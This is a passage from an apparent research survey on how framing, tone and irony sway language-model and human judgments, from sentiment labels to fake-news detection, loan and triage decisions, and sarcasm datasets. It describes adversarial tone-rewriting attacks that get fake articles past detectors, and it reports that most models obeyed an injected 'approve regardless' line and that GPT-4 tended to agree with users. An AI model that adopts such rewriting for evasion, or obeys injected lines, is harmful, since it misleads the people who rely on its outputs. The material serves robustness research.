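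The clause GPT-4 added sometimes outweighed the rest of the statement in the workers' judgment, but not always. One reviewer "can't complain at all" given the price, and when GPT-4 added that the quality was "sub-par", four of the five workers called the statement negative. Another reviewer promised not to waste money on a product again, and four of five workers still called the statement negative after GPT-4 added that it had been a valuable lesson.

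Lior and colleagues gave the same statements to eleven language models and correlated each model's answers with the workers'. The lowest correlations were 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4o, where 1 is the maximum. GPT-5-mini reached 0.61, no better than some smaller open models, and its answers account for about 37% of the variation in the workers' scores. No model could have reached 1, because the workers disagreed among themselves. On a set of control statements, individual workers matched the majority of the others in only 60% to 81% of cases. Correlation also ignores overall level, so a model that sided with the added clause far more often than people did could still score well.

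People and every model except GPT-4o were more easily swayed by a positive clause added to a negative statement than by the reverse. Lior and colleagues link this to earlier research in which positive framing worked best when the event felt close to the reader, as a first-person statement might. A simpler explanation, which remains possible for people but is less likely for models, is that GPT-4 wrote stronger positive clauses because it imitated the examples in its prompts. In the positive example, a failed maths test became an opportunity "to learn and improve in the future", while the negative example was only a complaint about having spent too long studying for an A. The models showed the same asymmetry on a new set of reframings that Gemini-2.5-flash wrote without the examples, but crowdworkers never labelled that set.

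A larger problem with using WildFrame to study tone is that its reframings add a clause with new content. Sub-par quality is a new fact about the product, and it gives readers good reason to think the review less favourable. Lior and colleagues acknowledge that they define framing broadly enough to include added information. WildFrame therefore tests how models and people weigh a compliment against a complaint. It doesn't isolate tone as the beef experiment did, so a model that follows the added clause hasn't been swayed by wording alone.

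One part of the study comes closer to isolating over-sensitivity to wording. Gemini reworded GPT-4's reframings with instructions to keep the facts and vary the tone, word order or phrasing. When a model had called a statement positive or negative, it changed that label for the reworded version in just under 30% of cases. In the new set, where the reframing itself was different, about 55% of the answers changed. So what the reframing conveys seems to matter more than how it is worded. Many of the changes that followed rewording could still be over-sensitivity. But the prompt invited changes of tone and nobody labelled the results, so some of the new answers may have been correct.

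The clearest evidence of error comes from statements on which all five workers agreed and GPT-5-mini did not. The model was over-sensitive to "I love it! But it's too expensive", answering "negative", while the workers took the price as a minor complaint and answered "positive". By the workers' label, it was under-sensitive to a statement that childhood abuse causes terrible trauma but also offers a chance for resilience and growth. All the workers called this statement positive, and the model called it negative. But the model's answer is hard to call unreasonable, and people would surely agree with it if asked how they regard abuse.

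### When three readers out of five change their label

Unanimous cases are easy to score. For a hypothetical split, suppose all five readers call the original complaint about Wendy's customer service negative, but three call the paraphrase "could use some improvement" neutral and two still call it negative. The majority label changes from negative to neutral, while a graded label, which keeps the proportions, changes from 0% neutral to 60% neutral.

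Suppose three classifiers all classified the original correctly. For the rewrite, they assign different levels of confidence to "neutral" and the rest to "negative".

| Confidence in "neutral" | Answer | By the majority label | Distance from the readers' 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | negative | wrong | 60 points |
| 45% | negative | wrong | 15 points |
| 99% | neutral | right | 39 points |

The second classifier is under-sensitive when scored against the majority label, and no better than the first, which didn't respond to the change of tone at all. It is the best of the three when scored against the graded label, because it comes closest to predicting how readers divide. The third classifier scores perfectly against the majority label, although it is almost certain about a sentence that two of five readers judge differently. A researcher who counts every flip as a successful attack would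 say that the third classifier was fooled and the other two were robust.

The majority label is also unstable. If 60% of all possible readers would answer "neutral", a new panel of five would still have a majority for "negative" about 32% of the time, so the attack's success would depend on who was on the panel. A graded label from five readers is noisy too, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points, but these errors tend to average out over hundreds of sentences.

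Lior and colleagues use both majority and graded labels. They count a statement as shifted for people if at least three workers chose the sentiment of the added clause, but they calculate the correlations from the share of workers who did. In one of their examples, GPT-4 added that a well-performing product was "quite pricey", and the workers split three to two in favour of "positive". A model that switches to "negative" disagrees with the majority but agrees with two of the five workers. Treating that answer as an error equal to the one about "I love it!" would be misleading. For attacks, it seems better to count a success only when readers clearly agree that the label stayed the same, and to use graded labels for the remaining texts.

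### Sharing human framing effects or resisting them

Lior and colleagues say that whether models should be influenced by framing as people are depends on the task. They think human-like sensitivity may help in education or mental health, where encouraging language can motivate people. In legal or regulatory work, they would prefer a model that isn't affected by framing.

The argument that a model should respond to tone as readers do is more direct for a sentiment classifier, because readers supply the reference labels. A classifier whose output never changed with tone would often be wrong.

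The argument for resisting comes mainly from research on decisions. As Sher and McKenzie explain in *Framing Effects*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held that any rational theory of choice must satisfy "description invariance", meaning that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. People violate this principle. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, participants considered a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the sure option was described as saving 200 of them, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same option was described as 400 deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

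Language models can be at least as inconsistent. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording of a decision problem raised the share of answers choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. *DeFrame* (2026) treats such inconsistency as a fairness risk, because the amount of bias researchers measure in a model depends on how they word the question. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) looks at numerical comparisons, where the right answer is fixed, so any shift caused by the wording is an error.

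Sher and McKenzie reply that two logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information. Speakers tend to mention what stands out to them, so they are more likely to give a research team's "success rate" if the team is generally impressive and its "failure rate" if it isn't, even when the numbers are the same. A listener who thinks better of a team described by its success rate is therefore making a sensible inference. Flusberg and colleagues agree that it is rational to respond differently to different framings of the same situation.

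This defence works only if the speaker's choice of words reflects what they know or think. A shop that prints "75% lean" on every pack, whatever the quality, tells customers nothing about the beef's quality. An attacker's rewrite is similar, because the attacker chose the words for their effect on the classifier. A model should therefore give the wording little weight when judging the beef, but should still report that the wording is favourable when judging the text.

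The same model can have both abilities, so sharing and resisting need not exclude each other. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer without reasoning first, and had them choose between saving lives for certain and gambling. Reading extra information reduced the framing effect in most models, much as tasting the beef did for people. But the effect fell below the paper's threshold of 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 comparisons. The paper also cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models are largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

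That insensitivity to framing need not make reasoning models worse at sentiment analysis, since a model can recognise that "400 people will die" sounds grimmer than "200 people will be saved" and still make the same choice. But it could if developers train a model to give the same answer to every pair of equivalent descriptions, even when the question is about tone. Developers could check for this by asking the model which description in each pair sounds more favourable and which option it would choose under each. The model should recognise the difference in tone but choose the same option both times.

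## Changes of tone when the task is something else

Changing the tone of a news story doesn't change whether it is true. If a rewrite keeps every fact and changes only the tone, a fake news detector that switches from a right answer to a wrong one has made a mistake, and evaluators don't need to ask readers how the new version feels. Tone-changing rewrites are therefore a fair test of a fake news detector, even though they are hard to score against a sentiment classifier. The difficulty here is confirming that the rewrite kept every fact.

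### Fake news in a new tone

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, told a language model to rewrite news articles with positive, negative or neutral sentiment, without changing any facts, summarising or expanding. Detectors then labelled each version real or fake. The articles came from two standard collections, PolitiFact (political news) and GossipCop (celebrity news). The PolitiFact test set has only 45 real and 45 fake articles, while GossipCop's has 792 of each.

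Earlier research had linked fake news to negative sentiment and true news to positive sentiment, so in their main test Tahmasebi and colleagues made the real articles negative and the fake ones positive. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 before and after the change, averaged over the two labels.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on news | 81.33 → 59.82 | 74.05 → 57.96 |
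| SheepDog, trained to ignore writing style | 89.92 → 78.44 | 77.08 → 70.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 72.66 → 67.74 | 54.38 → 50.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 58.40 → 53.25 | 46.82 → 41.35 |

The two prompted models' scores fell least, but they also started closer to 50, roughly what random guessing would score. All four detectors are small by the standards of late 2026.

Tahmasebi and colleagues also gave Llama all three versions of every PolitiFact article. It recognised all 45 real articles and caught 22 of the 45 fakes in their original versions.

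| New tone | Real articles now called fake | Caught fakes now called real | Missed fakes now caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Negative | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Neutral | 5 | 10 | 4 |

Llama tended to call neutral articles real and emotional ones fake, whether the emotion was positive or negative. So the main test did not use the tone that best helps a fake article avoid detection. Rewriting in a neutral tone got 10 of the 22 caught fakes past Llama, an attack success rate of 45%. It also led Llama to catch four fakes it had missed, but a forger who could try both versions would keep the originals of those four, and Llama would then catch only 12 of the 45 fakes. A result based on ten articles could be due to chance, but on GossipCop neutral rewrites got 128 of 267 caught fakes past Llama and led it to catch only 62 of the 525 it had missed.

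This is also closer to a real attack than the main test is. Someone who publishes fake news wants to disguise fake articles and has no obvious reason to make true ones gloomier.

Llama's reliance on tone has some basis. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that news agencies try to sound neutral while fake news often relies on emotion. If so, tone is useful evidence about an unaltered article, but it stops being useful once a forger can change it with a one-line prompt. The "75% lean" label is similarly uninformative when a shop prints it on every pack.

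Their defence, AdSent, removes the cue by neutralising the tone of every article before classifying it. Its detector is a Llama model fine-tuned only on neutralised articles. AdSent scored 89.90 on the original PolitiFact articles and 87.76 on neutral versions, while SheepDog fell from 89.92 to 82.98. Some of the advantage may come from the larger model, because Tahmasebi and colleagues did not compare AdSent with a Llama fine-tuned on the original articles. Still, AdSent nearly matched SheepDog on the original articles without using tone, as one would expect if the right answer doesn't depend on it. Neutralising the text would ruin a sentiment classifier, because there the right answer does depend on tone.

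The correct label may depend on tone in a third collection, LUN, whose "fake" class combines hoaxes with satire and propaganda. A neutral tone doesn't stop a text from being a hoax, but propaganda without its emotional language may no longer be propaganda, so a detector that stops flagging it could be right.

### Whether the facts survived

An expert in misinformation compared 30 of the PolitiFact rewrites with their originals, ten for each tone, and marked whether any fact had changed. All ten neutral versions passed, but only seven of the ten negative ones did. Most of the failures were in quotations. When the model made an article negative, it sometimes made the quotations more negative too.

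A changed fact matters more in a real article than in a fake one, because a false story with an altered detail is usually still false. A true story with an invented quotation is partly fabricated, so a detector that calls it fake is partly right. The main test used negative rewrites for the real articles, where this problem arises.

If three in ten of the 45 negative rewrites altered a fact, 13 or 14 articles were affected. RoBERTa's loss of 21.5 points corresponds to about 19 of the 90 articles, treating F1 as roughly equal to accuracy. In the worst case, RoBERTa's new errors include every altered article, "fake" is now the right label for all of them, and the real loss is only about 6 points. If RoBERTa misclassified altered and unaltered articles equally often, the loss would be nearer 15 points. If one bad quotation doesn't make an article fake, the loss is still the full 21.5 points.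 Even allowing for the objection, RoBERTa probably has a real weakness, though its size is uncertain.

Altered quotations could explain all of Llama's smaller loss, since a fall of 4.92 points is four or five articles. Llama's result is also less exact than it looks, because the counts by tone imply an F1 of about 63 for the combination in the main test, not 67.74.

Ten articles per tone is very little evidence. A failure rate of 30% in a sample of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and ten passes out of ten don't rule out a true failure rate of 25%. Neutral rewriting can also fail, because a model can turn a false claim into a true report by adding "critics say", but the expert found no such case. The evidence for validity is therefore stronger for the attack that neutralises fake articles, and its 45% success rate is probably close to what it would be if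 only valid rewrites counted.

Readers are less reliable judges of the label here than in sentiment analysis, because the tone can mislead them too. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026), a language model reworded 191,817 true and false claims in five ways, such as making them emotional or sensationalist or appealing to authority. Across 2,400 human judgments, the framing affected how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect for true ones. A check on a rewrite should therefore test whether it states the same facts, not whether readers still believe it.

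Even that check is easy to get wrong. De Lima and colleagues had a second model compare each rewording with its original, and it rejected about 8% of the rewordings. Yet in one of their examples, the original claim is that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas, and the emotional version mentions only Texas. The omission does no harm when the claim is true, but if the original had wrongly named Houston, it would have turned a false claim into a true one.

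Tone may not have caused the detectors' losses at all, since any rewriting by a language model changes a text in other ways. Tahmasebi and colleagues' main test has no group of articles that a model paraphrased without changing the tone. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, measured the effect of ordinary paraphrase by having three programs paraphrase real and fake news about COVID-19 and testing 17 detectors. Every detector did worse on every set of paraphrases, but not by much. BERT's F1 fell from 93.0 to 92.2 with GPT's paraphrases, 90.2 with Llama's and 87.7 with those of an older program, Pegasus. RoBERTa's loss of 21.5 points is far larger, although the detectors and articles differ. Das and Dodge also found that paraphrases could shift in sentiment while an automatic measure still rated them as very similar to the originals, so some of these smaller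 losses may also come from tone.

Comparing the three tones in Tahmasebi and colleagues' results gives better evidence. The same kind of prompt produced all the versions, but Llama accepted ten of the caught fakes as real in neutral form and only two in negative form. Rewriting in general can't explain that difference.

### Emotion in the question

The tone of the user's question can also change. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before questions from six standard tests, covering mathematics, medicine, reading, general reasoning, common sense and social situations. GPT-4o wrote these sentences to express happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, and left the questions unchanged. For example, "I feel like crying over this mess" was added before a question about saving for a vacation, but the correct answer was still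 to stop eating lunch out.

Most effects on accuracy were small. Four models had baseline accuracies of 94% to 95% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and adding an emotional sentence at the start changed these by −1.8 to +0.5 points. On medical questions, replacing "I am angry" with "I am extremely angry" made little further difference, and sentences written by people had about the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

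Accuracy varied more on the social questions, where the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's. A model could most easily mistake the user's feelings for part of the situation on these questions. If a question asks how somebody will react to a friend's mistake, a model might treat an angry sentence just before it as evidence of that reaction.

As Zhao and colleagues point out, a small change in accuracy doesn't prove that a model's answers stayed the same, because new errors and new corrections can cancel out. They trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, and on all five tests where they tried it, it scored at least as high as the average for using one emotion throughout. If emotion never changed an answer, the program's choices could not have affected accuracy.

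Rewording the mathematics problems lowered accuracy more than adding emotion to them did. The drop ranged from 1.3 to 7.8 points, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that paraphrase takes the problems further from what the models are used to. But the paraphrases meant to convey surprise lowered all four models' accuracy by similar amounts, between 6.6 and 7.8 points. This uniformity suggests that some of these paraphrases may have dropped or changed a number, in which case the models were solving a different problem.

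An accuracy test can't detect a change in how a model answers. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't* (Bardol, 2025) tried to measure this with 52 questions, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. One neutral version was "Does coffee improve concentration?" Its positive version called the benefit obvious, and its negative version called it dubious and asked "Don't you think so?" GPT-4 answered every version once and then labelled its own answer as affirmative, negative or neutral.

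| Version of the question | Affirmative | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50.0% | 48.1% | 1.9% |
| Neutral | 15.4% | 73.1% | 11.5% |
| Negative | 34.6% | 53.8% | 11.5% |

The design doesn't support Bardol's interpretation of the many affirmative answers to negative questions as an "emotional rebound", in which the model comforts a frustrated user. An affirmative answer to "It's dubious, don't you think so?" may mean either that coffee works or that the claim is dubious. If GPT-4 used the rating in the second sense, the table shows a model that tends to agree with whatever the user suggests. The questions also differ in more than emotion, since "obvious" and "dubious" express opinions about the answer.

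Bardol also reports that the effect disappears on sensitive topics such as justice and drugs. But in the table for those topics, 67% of the answers to negative questions were negative, compared with 8% for neutral questions and none for positive ones. (The text and tables disagree on other figures too.)

Some of Bardol's examples show the difference between a change of answer and a change of tone. When a user asked confidently about gun control, GPT-4 replied that the laws may reduce crime, depending on the social context. It told a sceptical user that they might help, but that success isn't guaranteed. The second reply sounds more doubtful, but both make roughly the same claim. If GPT-4 had told one user that the laws work and the other that they don't, at least one answer would have been wrong. A sentiment score can't distinguish a change of tone from a change of answer, because a kind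 opening sentence raises the score as easily as a different conclusion does. A better test is whether somebody who relied on the reply would believe or do something different.

### Decisions about the same facts

Decisions are easier to compare than conversational replies because a model has to pick an option. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test called FRAGILE from 24,070 scenarios in which a model chooses between two options. The scenarios include moral dilemmas, medical triage, Supreme Court cases and conflicts between a person's duties. Language models then reframed each scenario or its options by emphasising a particular value, describing the consequences as immediate or distant, or making an option more vivid.

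Hwang and colleagues report that the reframing changed 28.6% of decisions, averaged over the three small open models in the main experiment. They also measured how often an ordinary paraphrase changed the decision, averaged over the same models, and comparing the two rates changes how the 28.6% should be interpreted.

| Framing | Decisions changed by the framing | Decisions changed by a paraphrase |
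|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on a value | 41.1% | 20.3% |
| Immediate or distant consequences | 30.4% | 19.7% |
| More vivid wording | 13.3% | 14.6% |

Vividness comes closest to a pure change of tone, and it had no more effect than ordinary rewording. The other two framings clearly had more. But Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option a model preferred and then framed the scenario in favour of the other one. A paraphrase favours neither option, so part of the gap reflects a more determined attempt to change the decision.

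Some of the facts probably changed too. In one illustration, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator could consistently remove the first and keep the second, since only the first is described as harmful. Three annotators gave the value framings an average of 4.51 out of 5 for preserving the facts, but under their scoring guide, shifts of emphasis did not count as factual changes.

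The problem is worse with framing by time, because how soon a patient needs help often decides medical triage. Framing by time changed 78.8% of Llama's triage decisions and over 60% of those by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. In these cases, the rewrite emphasized the immediate effects of helping the patient the model had not chosen and the distant effects of helping the one it had. A triage nurse who heard only those descriptions might well switch too.

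Many of the moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a changed decision there shows inconsistency but not which choice was wrong. A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate, by sticking to a bad choice. Hwang and colleagues' remedy, which tells the model to rely on its core values and adjusts its internal representation of the scenario, reduced Llama's rate of changed decisions from 28.6% to 13.2%. Where right answers existed, accuracy on triage rose by up to 8.2 points, but Llama's accuracy on conflicts between duties fell by 14.3 points under the time framing.

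When explicit rules fix the answer, emotion seems to matter very little. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, had eight models decide loan applications, appeals over grades and emergency triage cases. In one loan case, the rules required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672, so the right decision was to refuse. The models saw this case both with a harrowing story about the applicant's housing and with an equally long passage on an irrelevant subject, such as a botanical garden. In another version, the score was 700 and the right decision was to approve.

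The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Only 2.9% of paired decisions differed, about equally in each direction. The version with changed evidence matters just as much, because a model that always refused would also appear unaffected by emotion. The models gave the right decision in 82.2% of these cases, including nearly all the financial and medical ones. In two of the grade appeals, however, they were right only about half the time, which shows that they were under-sensitive to evidence that should have counted.

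Chun and Elkins had told the models to ignore the stories, so they also ran a version without that instruction, which gave a shift of +1.0 points (interval −2.5 to +4.6). In a separate experiment, they removed the rules against personal appeals and placed the story among the facts of the case, which gave a shift of +2.4 points (interval −1.1 to +5.8). Neither result shows a clear effect or rules out a modest one. The estimate rose to +8.2 points in a grade appeal that depended on the vague standard of "substantial progress", which leaves more room for a story to matter than a numeric rule does, though the interval still included zero.

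The average can also stay near zero while many individual decisions change. When another model wrote more persuasive stories for a smaller trial, the approval rate rose by only 0.6 points, yet 43.2% of the paired decisions differed, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.9% in the main test. Models that resist emotional appeals can still be swayed by other text in a prompt, as seven of the eight models followed a one-line instruction to approve regardless.

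Chun and Elkins contrast these results with the behavior of jurors, who are often influenced by evidence a judge has told them to disregard. No people decided the same cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the models followed the rules closely.

### When tone is evidence of what someone needs

Chun and Elkins wrote their stories so that nothing in them bore on the decision, and they acknowledge that this is rarely true of real appeals. A story of hardship may suggest that a borrower's income is unstable, and a patient's distress may accompany a more serious condition. Their triage rules excluded distress and relied on measurements such as oxygen level, so a model that ignored distress was right. In a hospital that lets nurses consider distress, the same model would be ignoring evidence.

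In conversation, tone often reveals more about the person than about the question. Someone who feels like crying over their budget needs the same advice about lunches as someone cheerful, but a friend would probably also ask what was wrong. A model can't ask that on a multiple-choice test. If it could, an evaluator who counted asking as an error would be treating what most people consider tact as over-sensitivity.

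Sometimes the tone of a message should change the content of the reply as well as its manner. Suppose someone asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. The dose is the same whatever the person's mood, but if the message sounds despairing, it is more likely that they are thinking of self-harm, and a good reply would check on their safety before discussing doses. A model that gave the same reply to neutral and despairing versions of the question would be consistent, but it would have missed the most important thing in the despairing one.

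A test of tone in prompts needs one reference label for the facts in the reply and another for how the reply is delivered. If a maximum dose, a sum or a credit threshold changes with the tone, that is an error. People have to judge case by case whether the reply should be gentler, be longer or begin with a question, because that depends on what the tone reveals about the user.

It also matters who chose the tone and why. Distress is informative when people express it because they feel it. If loan applicants learned that desperate letters win approval, calm applicants would start writing them too, and a lender could no longer tell from a letter who was in trouble.

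## Irony and the gap between human and model judgments

An ironic text can express the opposite of the attitude its words suggest. If putting "Great" in front of "the manager fired forty workers" makes a classifier switch from "negative" to "positive", the classifier has made an error, and the rewrite counts as a successful attack.

This assumes that readers see the irony. If they take "Great" at face value, the right label is positive and the classifier is correct. Readers miss irony fairly often, and they also see it where the writer meant none.

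### How readers recover the attitude

Readers infer that "Great, the manager fired forty workers" is ironic because people seldom welcome layoffs, even though nothing in its grammar marks the irony. That inference relies on knowledge about layoffs and a guess about the writer, and it is wrong if the writer is an investor who wanted cuts. Song and colleagues connect this to theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to other people. They note that "Yeah, right" can be sincere agreement or a sarcastic dismissal, depending on the context and perhaps the speaker's intonation. Written text has no intonation, so readers depend more on context.

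A hashtag can supply some of that context. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) re-examined an older collection of tweets that annotators had judged with tags such as #sarcasm removed. The annotators labeled 58% of the 831 originally tagged tweets as not sarcastic. Some of those tweets' writers may have been talking about sarcasm instead of using it, but others probably added the tag because they doubted that readers would recognize the sarcasm without it.

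Irony also doesn't always reverse the sentiment of the words. Oprea and Magdy had a linguist sort 777 tweets that their authors considered sarcastic. In 569 of them, the words contradicted the facts. The rest were satire, overstatements, understatements and rhetorical questions. In one overstatement, the author called meeting old schoolmates at a vape shop the worst part of giving up cigarettes, but explained that many other things about quitting are harder. The words are more negative than the author's real attitude, but the author isn't praising the encounter. A program that reversed the sentiment of every ironic text would get this one wrong.

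### Sarcasm that readers miss and sarcasm that nobody meant

Oprea and Magdy built their dataset to separate intended sarcasm, which the author meant, from perceived sarcasm, which the audience sees. They asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. For part of the collection, three other people judged each tweet, and the majority decided the perceived label. These readers were all the same gender and from the same country, because earlier research had found that both affect how people define sarcasm.

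| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| **The author meant sarcasm** | 61 | 26 |
| **The author meant none** | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they considered sarcastic were sincere. They agreed with the authors on 83% of all tweets, but always answering "not sarcastic" would have scored 81%. They didn't agree much with each other either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair.

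The true share of missed sarcasm may be higher. Users submitted 1,236 sarcastic tweets, but quality checks removed more than a third, including those whose writers could not clearly explain the sarcasm. Readers would probably have struggled to detect it in many of these tweets.

If readers miss the irony in a rewrite, its label isn't the one the attacker claims. Readers also saw sarcasm in 50 of 372 sincere tweets (13%), so a paraphrase of sincere praise can sound sarcastic by accident. For example, changing "good phone" to "what a truly magnificent phone" may sound mocking to some readers. If a classifier then switches from positive to negative, its new label may match those readers' interpretation.

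Oprea and Magdy recommend considering the author's intention in tasks such as opinion mining, which aims to find out what people think, and the audience's interpretation in tasks such as detecting hate speech. Relying on intention is sensible for ordinary tweets, whose authors have real opinions to report, but it doesn't work for an attacker's rewrites. An attacker could change "the food was bad" to "the food was good", declare the new version sarcastic, and count the classifier's switch to positive as a success. Only readers can provide a label that doesn't depend on the attacker's word.

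Even a sincere author's label can be unfair to a model. One tweet in the dataset thanks a writer for being entertaining at a book signing and adds that the event did not disappoint. According to the tweet's author, the writer had berated them there. Nothing in the tweet hints at this, so almost any reader would call it positive. A classifier that does the same is wrong if the task is to find the author's real opinion, but it could not have found that opinion by reading the text better. This could not be an adversarial example under Suggala and colleagues' definition, which requires people to label the altered text correctly.

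### Plain versions by the same authors

*SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) was a competition for sarcasm detection programs in English and Arabic. It used sarcastic tweets submitted by users, who also wrote how they would say the same thing without sarcasm. In one pair, the sarcastic text begins "Gotta love people who follow you and unfollow", and the plain version begins "I dislike people who follow me".

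These pairs look like a natural test of sentiment-preserving paraphrase because the person who held the opinion wrote both versions. In most attacks, an annotator or a program has to judge whether a rewrite kept the original opinion. A tester could check that a sentiment classifier labels the plain version negative, then use the sarcastic version as the rewrite. If the classifier labels "dislike" negative but "gotta love" positive, it has relied on the positive wording and misclassified the writer's attitude.

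Many of the pairs differ in more than irony, however. The table describes five examples from the two datasets.

| Sarcastic text | Author's plain version | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Gotta love" people who follow and then unfollow | dislikes such people | very little |
| asks whether a firm's drivers all take a course in tailgating | asks the firm to tell its drivers not to tailgate | the tone is more polite |
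| thanks a writer for an entertaining book signing | is angry about being embarrassed in front of an audience | there are new facts |
| says a gambler's winnings of five thousand "will do him for a while" | says the money will last him only a month | there is a new fact |
| praises the footballer Mohammad Salah for saving a fish from drowning | says that Salah is holding a fish | the mockery is gone |

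Only the first pair is clearly a sentiment-preserving paraphrase. The tailgating pair comes close, but a reader could call the polite request neutral. In the last pair, the plain version reports what Salah is doing and expresses no attitude, so a classifier that switches to neutral is right. The gambler had missed a much larger win of 295,000, according to that tweet's author, but neither version mentions it.

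Satire can change a text's literal factual claims. In one satirical text, the author pretends to believe that the moon landings were fake, while the plain version says they were real. Both convey the same message, but a fact-checking program that read them literally would find opposite claims. Irony in such texts can therefore affect the right answer even in a task unrelated to sentiment.

The researchers asked the authors to convey the same message without sarcasm, a looser requirement than keeping every fact and the overall sentiment, so these differences don't mean the authors did a bad job. In the Arabic data, some plain versions aren't the authors' own, because Abu Farha and colleagues hired native speakers to improve or replace unhelpful ones.

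In the competition, programs had to identify the sarcastic text in each pair. The best program was right on 87.0% of English pairs and 93.0% of Arabic ones, where guessing would give 50%. Detecting sarcasm in single texts was harder, and the best F1 scores for the sarcastic class were 0.605 in English and 0.563 in Arabic. Pairs are easier partly because exactly one text in each is sarcastic. Differences in style may also help. In Oprea and Magdy's collection, the sarcastic tweets averaged about 20 words and the plain versions 14, so picking the longer text would probably beat guessing.

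The competition did not measure whether a sentiment classifier gives both texts in a pair the same label. The data also have no sentiment labels from readers, so a tester would have to collect them. The English test set has 200 pairs, so five ratings for each text would take 2,000 judgments, which is little work for this field.

### How far readers disagree about irony

Most datasets keep only the majority's answer, which hides how many annotators disagreed with it. EPIC, a collection of English posts from Twitter and Reddit, keeps every annotator's label. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports a 66% disagreement rate for EPIC, with an average of nearly five annotators per post. The rate is about the same for hate speech in another dataset (69%) and lower for abusive language in a third (46%).

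The rate sounds worse than it is if it counts every post on which at least one annotator disagreed with the others. Suppose that each of five annotators independently gives the minority answer 20% of the time. All five will agree on only about a third of posts, even though four out of five individual labels match the majority answer. Most posts could therefore still have a clear majority label.

MultiPICo extends this approach to nine languages. It contains 18,778 post-and-reply pairs, and 506 people judged whether the replies were ironic, usually with about five people judging each reply. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, Learning With Disagreements, that used MultiPICo and required programs to predict how people's judgments would differ.

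In one part of the competition, programs predicted the share of annotators who would call each reply ironic. The best program's error corresponds to missing the actual share by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for always predicting the typical split. Much of the remaining error may be unavoidable. If 30% of all readers would find a reply ironic, a prediction of exactly 30% would still miss the share in a panel of five by about 17 points on average.

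In the other part, programs had to predict how each individual annotator would label a reply. Always predicting the most frequent label was wrong 31.6% of the time. The best program was wrong 28.9% of the time, and only it did significantly better than this rule. It used other labels by the same annotators, which helped a great deal, while information such as their age and gender made almost no difference. So matching readers to authors by gender and country, as Oprea and Magdy matched their readers to each other, probably won't remove most of the disagreement.

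People also disagree about degrees of sarcasm. The competition's second sarcasm dataset has ratings from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely). In one of its imagined situations, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Two of the four raters gave the reply a 1. The other two gave it a 2 and a 3, perhaps because it lacks the exclamation mark.

Leonardelli and colleagues also included a paraphrase dataset. In an example from it, four annotators rated whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are paraphrases on a scale from −5 to +5, and gave scores of −3, −1, +4 and +5. Such disagreement makes it hard to treat "paraphrase" as an objective category. Annotators can therefore disagree about both whether an ironic rewrite says the same thing as the original and whether it is ironic.

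### Detecting irony and judging its sentiment

Most irony results for language models concern detection. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, tested two small models from 2024 on English tweets that people had labelled as ironic or not. GPT-4o-mini's best F1 score, averaged over both classes, was 0.76, with four examples in the prompt. Gemini-1.5-flash reached 0.60 when it reasoned step by step, up from about 0.41 with a simple prompt.

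With the simple prompt, Gemini called almost every tweet ironic and recognised only 6% of the non-ironic ones. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 38% but made GPT-4o-mini worse. For example, one sincere tweet called it "kind of amazing" that the Denver basketball team had obtained two players in exchange for one. GPT-4o-mini classified the tweet correctly with the simple prompt, but with step-by-step reasoning it decided that the unequal trade might be ironic and labelled the tweet ironic. Readers also mistake sincere tweets for ironic ones, as the 50 sincere tweets in Oprea and Magdy's test show.

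A model that is bad at detecting irony may still judge sentiment well. Gemini scored 0.85 on the sentiment of film reviews with a simple prompt, so it did not treat all praise as irony in that task. Asking whether a text contains irony may encourage a model to look for it. Conversely, a model that recognises irony when asked may still rate an ironic text as positive in a sentiment task because of its positive words.

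A correct irony label doesn't settle a text's sentiment. In one MultiPICo exchange, someone replies to "Oh dear" by saying that wine has fixed everything. All three annotators called the reply ironic, but the writer may be unhappy and joking about it, or may simply be having a nice evening.

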